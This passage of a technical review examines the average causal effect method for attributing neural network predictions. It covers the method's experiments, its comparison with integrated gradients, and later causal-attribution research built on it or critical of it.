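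Their remedy was to draw a separate curve for each row of the data, holding the other features at that row's values. Changes along a curve are individual causal effects on the model's output, and the average of the curves is the partial dependence curve. Plotting the individual curves behind the ACE would let us see where effects cancel, and would need no extra computation if we already use the direct estimate.

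A single score can't show everything about what a neuron computes. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* describes a network that adds four numbers, with one hidden neuron summing the first pair and another summing the second. For the input (3, 4, 5, 2), both neurons have the value 7 and an IG score of 7, although they sum different pairs. Their ACEs would also be equal if all four numbers had the same distribution.

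### Experiments with a known answer

In two of their four experiments, Chattopadhyay and colleagues checked the ACE against something other than IG. In the first, they trained a three-layer network to identify three species of iris from the length and width of their petals and sepals. They plotted the ACE of each measurement against its value. Small petals had a positive ACE for *setosa*, medium petals for *versicolor* and large petals for *virginica*.

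They also trained a decision tree on the same data. The tree mostly separated the species by petal width, and in each range of widths where it predicted a species, the network's ACE for that species was positive. Balasubramanian later stressed that the tree had learned this independently, but its independence is also why it offers limited support. The tree shows a pattern in the data, and the network could have used a different one. The agreement suggests that both models found an obvious pattern and that the ACE reflected it. Partial dependence plots would have shown curves of the same shape.

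The other check used a generative network called a variational autoencoder, which learns to compress images into a few numbers and to reconstruct images from them. Chattopadhyay and colleagues trained a version called a β-VAE on handwritten digits. A β-VAE encourages each number to control a separate aspect of the image. Its decoder had ten inputs that specified the digit and ten continuous inputs for variations in its appearance. The researchers measured the effect of each input on each pixel by random sampling.

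The input for a given digit had positive ACEs at the pixels where that digit appears. One continuous input rotated the digit and another changed its size, while the other eight had no visible effect. The images the decoder produced as these inputs varied looked consistent with this.

The digit inputs provide the paper's strongest evidence because their role was known in advance. The roles of the continuous inputs were unknown, and the visual check repeats much of the ACE calculation, since both involve changing an input and seeing what happens to the image. Exactly one digit input must be 1, so setting the input for "3" to 1 forces the other nine to 0. This breaks the method's usual rule that setting one input leaves the others unchanged. Chattopadhyay and colleagues built this exception into the calculation by hand.

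### The comparison with Integrated Gradients

The remaining two experiments compare the method with integrated gradients (IG). Both comparisons judge a few saliency maps by eye, without a numerical score over many examples.

For the synthetic experiment, Chattopadhyay and colleagues generated sequences of at least ten numbers. In about half of the sequences, the first three numbers were close to 1 and the label was 1. In the others, the first three were close to −1 and the label was 0. All later numbers were noise around zero. The researchers trained a recurrent network, a gated recurrent unit (GRU) with a single hidden neuron, and it classified 98.94% of sequences correctly.

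The ACE gave the third number a score of 0, and IG gave it 0.2. To find out which was right, they replaced one number at a time with noise around zero and measured the share of sequences that the GRU misclassified. The last column has the figures from Chattopadhyay and colleagues' earlier poster:

| Replaced number | ACE | IG | Error, 2019 paper | Error, 2018 poster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.01068 | 0.01268 |
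| Second | 0.72 | 0.28 | 0.01072 | 0.01072 |
| Third | 0 | 0.2 | 0.01059 | 0.01059 |
| None | – | – | 0.01059 | 0.01059 |

Replacing the third number left the error unchanged. Chattopadhyay and colleagues concluded that the GRU did not use that number and that other inputs had biased the IG score.

This conclusion doesn't follow. All three numbers carry the same signal, so without the third, the first two still indicate the label. According to the paper's figures, replacing the first number adds only 90 errors per million sequences, and replacing the second adds 130. By this test, the GRU barely uses those two either, but it must use at least one of the three because nothing else in the sequence predicts the label. The error rate can also stay the same while the output changes, for example from 0.9 to 0.7. A more direct test would have varied only the third number and recorded the change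 in the output.

The IG score of 0.2 is evidence against the conclusion. By the dummy axiom, IG would be zero if the output never depended on the third number, so the output must depend on it somewhere on the line from the baseline to the input. The GRU might still ignore the third number in ordinary sequences, since that line can pass through inputs unlike any in the data. The ACE shown as 0 could also be negative, because the saliency maps show only positive scores.

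The two versions of the first error support different methods. If the error is 0.01068, the second number matters slightly more than the first, which matches the order of the ACE scores. If it is 0.01268, the first matters much more, which matches the order of the IG scores. One of the figures may be a typing error, or they may come from different runs. Either way, the data don't show that ACE did better. *A Causal Lens for Peeking into Black Box Predictive Models* (2020) reports that, in a later experiment with synthetic data, all three features that determined the class affected the network's output, but that was a different network.

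In the last experiment, Chattopadhyay and colleagues trained the aircraft network on flight recordings from NASA and examined its prediction of sideways acceleration 60 seconds after touchdown. They chose two flights, one normal and one that a flight data report marked as anomalous. According to the report, the runway was slippery and the pilot couldn't brake in time, which led to a steep acceleration after touchdown.

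For the anomalous flight, the ACE map showed strong effects from sideways and forward acceleration, pitch and roll over the previous seven seconds. The map for the normal flight had no clear structure. The two IG maps looked much more alike, and Chattopadhyay and colleagues took this as a point in favour of the ACE.

The contrast between the ACE maps could have a simpler explanation. The ACE of a reading depends only on its own value and its place in the sequence, so an unusual reading can get a large score whatever else is happening on the flight. Strong scores during an abnormal landing may mainly reflect abnormal readings. The report explains what happened to the aircraft, but it can't confirm which readings the network used for its prediction. We could test that by changing the readings that each method ranks highest on many flights and comparing how far the network's predictions move.

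## How later research used and criticised the method

Chattopadhyay and colleagues wrote that, to the best of their knowledge, theirs was the first "causal approach to attribution in neural networks". Later researchers have used their definition of causal effect, built it into training procedures and argued about what it leaves out. Much of that debate is about whether setting one input should change the others.

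### The claim to be first

In 2016, Datta, Sen and Zick had already published *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence*, on measuring how much each input influences a learning system's output. Chattopadhyay and colleagues don't cite this paper. In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) gave a causal argument for averaging over a model's other inputs, which is also the central step in the average causal effect (ACE). They acknowledged that Datta and colleagues' discussion contained all their ideas "at least implicitly".

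Chattopadhyay and colleagues discuss a 2017 paper in which Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola used causality to explain language-processing networks, and call it the closest work to their own. The 2017 method makes altered copies of an input, runs the model on each and fits a regularised linear regression to the results. They object that regression only learns correlations. This objection is weak here because regression misleads about causes mainly when a variable left out of it affects both the input and the outcome, and a network's output depends only on its inputs. If the regression includes all of them, the main danger is that a linear model fits the network badly.

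Treating a network as a causal graph wasn't new either. Chattopadhyay and colleagues credit the idea to *CausalGAN*, a 2017 paper on generative models. Since the ACE is a centred partial dependence curve, their clearest contribution is probably their approximations for large and recurrent networks.

Reddy and colleagues, who include Balasubramanian, a co-author of the 2019 paper, list five studies that "followed ACE as defined therein". Saha, Rathore and colleagues (2025), in *On Measuring Intrinsic Causal Attributions in Deep Neural Networks*, credit the 2019 paper with prompting several of the same studies. That influence is doubtful for at least one of them, CXPlain. According to *Causality Learning* (Xu, Duong and colleagues, 2020), CXPlain trains a second model to estimate how much a network's performance drops without a given feature, whereas the ACE doesn't involve performance.

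Xu and colleagues put the ACE first in their survey of causal methods for deep networks. They cover partial dependence separately, under visualisation, and don't mention that it describes the same curve as the ACE. Janzing and colleagues cite the 2019 paper as an example of a gradient-based method. This label is odd because the paper argues against gradients. It fits the Taylor approximation, which uses derivatives, but not the ACE itself.

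### Inputs to the model and features of the world

Janzing and colleagues were arguing about SHAP, a popular software package that computes Shapley values. A feature's Shapley value is the change in the expected prediction when that feature is revealed, averaged over every possible order of revealing the features one at a time, starting from the average prediction. Computing the expected prediction when only some features are known requires filling in the rest, either from data points that match the known features or from the whole dataset.

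Suppose a model returns its first input, so f(x₁, x₂) = x₁. Each input is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the two are always equal in the data. We want to explain the output for x₁ = x₂ = 1. The average prediction is ½. If we use only data points that match the revealed inputs and reveal x₂ first, we can infer that x₁ is 1, so the expected prediction rises by ½. If we reveal x₁ first, x₂ adds nothing. The Shapley value of x₂ is the average of these two contributions, ¼, although the model doesn't use x₂. If we instead draw the unrevealed inputs from the whole dataset, the Shapley value of x₂ is 0.

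Janzing and colleagues conclude that we should draw from the whole dataset, and their reason is causal. They distinguish the true features of an object from the numbers someone feeds into the model. The true features may cause one another in any way at all, but we can change one of the numbers without touching the rest. So if we set a group of inputs T to the values x_T,

E[Y | do(X_T = x_T)] = E[f(x_T, X_rest)],

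where the remaining inputs keep their usual joint distribution. If T contains a single input, this is the interventional expectation of the 2019 paper.

This is a better justification than the one Chattopadhyay and colleagues gave. They assumed that the features don't cause one another in the world, which is often false. Janzing and colleagues make no claim about the world, so they need only the fact that the inputs cause the output.

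The ACE violates the symmetry axiom when two inputs have different ranges. Janzing and colleagues also defend this behaviour in Shapley values. They argue that a value far from its mean contributes more to an unusual output than a value at its mean. In the product example with a = b = 5, a is at its average and b is far below its own, so violating the axiom may be reasonable.

Other researchers want to include effects that pass through other inputs. Heskes and colleagues (2020) developed causal Shapley values, which include these effects by using a causal graph of the real features. Reddy and colleagues argue for including them with the example of a network that predicts income from socioeconomic status, education and job role. In reality, status affects education, and both affect job role. For fairness, we might want status to have no direct effect on the predicted income but accept an effect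 through education and job role. An ordinary network has no connections between its inputs, so the ACE can't separate these two routes.

Reddy and colleagues identify the independence assumption as the limitation of the 2019 method, a shift in emphasis from 2022, when Balasubramanian called the assumption "often valid". In an example in their appendix, diet may cause both hypertension and heart disease, and they suggest that causal explanations would help a doctor make the right decision. However, as in Balasubramanian's blood-pressure example, the ACE would show only that the network relies on hypertension. The doctor would need a causal model of patients to learn that diet causes the hypertension.

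The choice depends on the question, as with the two figures in the loan example. An auditor checking which inputs a deployed model responds to should use Janzing and colleagues' approach, but someone who wants to know how going back to university would change their predicted income also needs the indirect effects.

### Adding connections between inputs

Reddy and colleagues build the indirect effects into the network. They start with a causal graph of the features and add a connection between two inputs wherever the graph has an arrow. In the loan example, this would mean a connection from expenses to cashflow, so that raising expenses could change the risk score by the full 0.4 instead of 0.2. Each pass through the training data has two phases:

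1. Freeze the new connections and train the rest of the network on the real inputs.
2. Take only the inputs without causes from the data, calculate the others through the new connections, and train everything together. A penalty on the squared difference between calculated and real values keeps the two close.

They can then split an effect into direct and indirect parts. For the direct effect, they change an input but hold the inputs it causes at their old values. For the indirect effect, they keep the input fixed and set the inputs it causes to the values they would take if it had changed. They describe the total effect as the sum of the two, which isn't true in general. Suppose the network outputs ab and, in the world, b always copies a. Raising a from 0 to 1 raises the output from 0 to 1, but the direct effect is 1 × 0 = 0 and the indirect effect is 0 × 1 = 0.

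Reddy and colleagues allow inputs to affect one another, which Chattopadhyay and colleagues did not, but they rule out the hidden common causes that the earlier method allowed. Their approach also requires knowing at least part of the causal graph and training a new network, so it can't explain one that is already in use.

### Accuracy against effects in the world

Reddy and colleagues compared several methods' scores with the true causal effects on four datasets. The synthetic one has three features. Auto-MPG concerns the fuel economy of cars, the lung cancer data concern shortness of breath, and the Sachs data concern proteins in cells. The comparison includes CREDO, an earlier training method from Balasubramanian's group. The figures are average root mean squared errors (RMSE), so lower is better:

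| Dataset | Integrated Gradients | 2019 method | Causal Shapley | CREDO | Reddy and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.26 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Auto-MPG | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Lung cancer | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Sachs | 1.05 | 0.71 | 0.32 | 1.05 | 0.22 |

On the synthetic data, most of the improvement came from one feature, W, which affects the outcome only through the other two. Its error fell from 0.09 with the 2019 method to 0.04, while the errors for the other two features barely changed. When Reddy and colleagues removed the connections leaving each feature, the average error went back up to 0.08.

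The results on real data are harder to interpret. On lung cancer, the new method beat causal Shapley values by 0.02, but its error varied by 0.33. Nobody knows the true graph for Auto-MPG, so Reddy and colleagues drew one from domain knowledge and asked GPT-3.5 whether each arrow was correct. They used this graph both in their method and to calculate the "true" effects, so any wrong arrow would affect both. The new network also predicted fuel economy less accurately than an ordinary one, with an error of 0.013 instead of 0.008, although accuracy on lung cancer was the same.

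A larger problem is that the true effects in this comparison are effects in the world, while the 2019 score measures effects on a network's output. If a network predicts shortness of breath from bronchitis and ignores smoking, an ACE of zero for smoking would be correct for that network, but this test would count it as an error because smoking causes bronchitis. The table is good evidence that we shouldn't read the ACE as a real-world effect, but it doesn't show whether the ACE describes the network correctly.

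Reddy and colleagues also leave a result unexplained in the appendix, where they test the indirect effects separately on the synthetic data. Their average error is 1.67, close to the 1.72 for causal Shapley values. For W, the error is 3.09, yet the error for its total effect was only 0.04. W has no direct effect in the synthetic data, so its true total and indirect effects are equal. Either the two tests use different scales, or the network learned a large false direct effect that happens to cancel the error in the indirect one.

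### Training networks with causal effects

CREDO comes from *Matching Learned Causal Effects of Neural Networks with Domain Priors*, which Kancheti, Reddy, Balasubramanian and Sharma presented at ICML in 2022. It adds a term to the training objective that pushes the effects a network learns towards effects that experts already know. The group had moved from measuring causal effects after training to shaping them during training. CREDO covers direct and total effects but not indirect ones. Compared with the 2019 method on an ordinary network, its error in the table is lower on lung cancer and higher on Sachs.

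Wang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive ACE*, used the ACE for domain generalisation, which means training a classifier to work on kinds of data it has never seen, such as sketches when it has trained on photographs. Their network first turns an image into a list of features, and a final layer turns the features into a class. They compute the ACE of every feature on the class, which gives each image a list of scores c. For each image, they pick one random image of the same class and one of a different class, and add this penalty to the training objective:

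max{distance(c, c_same) − distance(c, c_different) + 0.05, 0}.

The penalty is zero once the image's scores are at least 0.05 closer to those of its own class. The idea is that features should cause a class in the same way in every domain, even if the features look different.

However, the final layer in their experiments is linear, so the ACE is almost trivial. It is a feature's weight times the feature's distance from the middle of its range. For example, if a feature has weight 2 and ranges from 0 to 1, two images of the same class with values 0.7 and 0.4 have ACEs of 0.4 and −0.2. The difference of 0.6 is the weight times the difference between the two values. For images of the same class, the penalty therefore pulls the features themselves together, which Wang and colleagues say they want to avoid.

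The gains over standard training were small. Average accuracy rose from 98.1% to 98.5% on rotated handwritten digits, from 77.8% to 78.1% on VLCS (photographs from four sources), and from 87.2% to 87.3% on PACS (photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches). Wang and colleagues ran each experiment only twice, so the last two differences could easily be noise.

### Intrinsic contributions and actual causes

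Saha and colleagues adopt the 2019 paper's view of a network as a structural causal model (SCM) but ask how much each feature adds beyond what it inherits from its causes. In their relay race example, if runner A hands over late, runner B will hand over late too, and we should blame B only for any delay B adds.

Suppose a network takes the delays of A and B at their handovers and returns B's delay as its prediction of the team's finishing delay. B's delay is the sum of A's delay, which has variance 3, and an independent delay of B's own, which has variance 1. The ACE of A is zero at every value, because the output doesn't depend directly on A's delay. If the indirect effect through B is included, an extra minute of delay from A adds a minute to the prediction. The *intrinsic causal contribution* attributes 75% of the output's variance to A and 25% to B.

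To calculate this for real data, Saha and colleagues train a generative model of how the features cause one another, again assuming no hidden common causes. They compare their scores with those of seven other methods by setting the features rated unimportant to zero and measuring how much the network's output changes, where a smaller change is better. Their method ties with all but one of the others on the synthetic data, and does slightly better than the others on Auto-MPG and COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants.

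This benchmark does not include the average causal effect (ACE). That is a pity, because the ACE should do well on it. The test changes some inputs and leaves the others alone, so it measures what the network uses.

Strobel and colleagues (2026) also combine neural networks with SCMs, but don't cite the 2019 paper. They look for the actual causes of one prediction, which are the smallest sets of features whose change would have reversed it, if necessary with some other features held at their actual values. In their loan example, a network gives an applicant a risk score of 0.66, where 0.5 or more counts as high risk. Changing high expenses to low reduces the score to 0.41, so high expenses are a cause. In their model, removing the negative cashflow also changes the applicant's unsecured exposure, and it reverses the decision only if we hold the exposure fixed. An average over many applicants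 couldn't identify the causes of one applicant's result.

Unlike Reddy and colleagues, they keep the structural causal model (SCM) of the features separate from the network, because they see the two as having different roles. The SCM contains the domain knowledge and defines what an intervention on a feature means, while the network is the fixed predictor to be explained. A network may learn statistical dependencies between features, but it doesn't represent them as causal mechanisms. Combining the two would require a model trained as an SCM from the start. Keeping them separate also weakens the argument for adding connections between inputs, because we can use the SCM to compute how changing one feature affects the others, then run the original network on the result.

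In a case study on food assistance in the United States, ignoring the links between features raised the median number of causes per decision from 23 to 50. Of those causes, 14.9% were spurious according to the researchers' causal model. Like Reddy and colleagues, the researchers judged correctness against a model of the world. The method also requires every feature to be true or false, so it would need further work to handle most of the inputs in the 2019 experiments.

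### Interventions on hidden neurons

All these methods explain an output in terms of inputs. Chattopadhyay and colleagues removed the hidden neurons from their causal model, and Saha and colleagues still do the same, so neither method can show how an input produces its effect inside the network.

Other researchers intervene on the hidden neurons directly. Xu and colleagues describe work in which Bau and colleagues found hidden units in image-generating networks that correspond to a recognisable kind of object, then forced those units on or off and measured the effect on the picture. In causal mediation analysis, researchers measure how much of an input's effect passes through a chosen part of the network. Vig and colleagues (2020) used it to study gender bias in language models, and Reddy and colleagues call this the closest work to their own. Reddy and colleagues measure indirect effects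 that pass through other inputs, while mediation analysis can follow an effect through the network's own components.

Causal abstraction tests whether hidden neurons play the same roles as the variables in a simpler algorithm. For example, the network that adds four numbers has one hidden neuron for each pair. For the input (3, 4, 5, 2), both neurons have the value 7, and the output is 14. To find out which pair the first neuron adds, we run the network on (1, 1, 9, 9), copy that neuron's value into the original run and leave the second neuron at 7. If the first neuron adds the first pair, its new value is 2 and the output becomes 9, but if it adds the second pair, its new value is 18 and the output becomes 25. The ACEs of the four inputs would be the same in both cases, because both networks compute the same sum.
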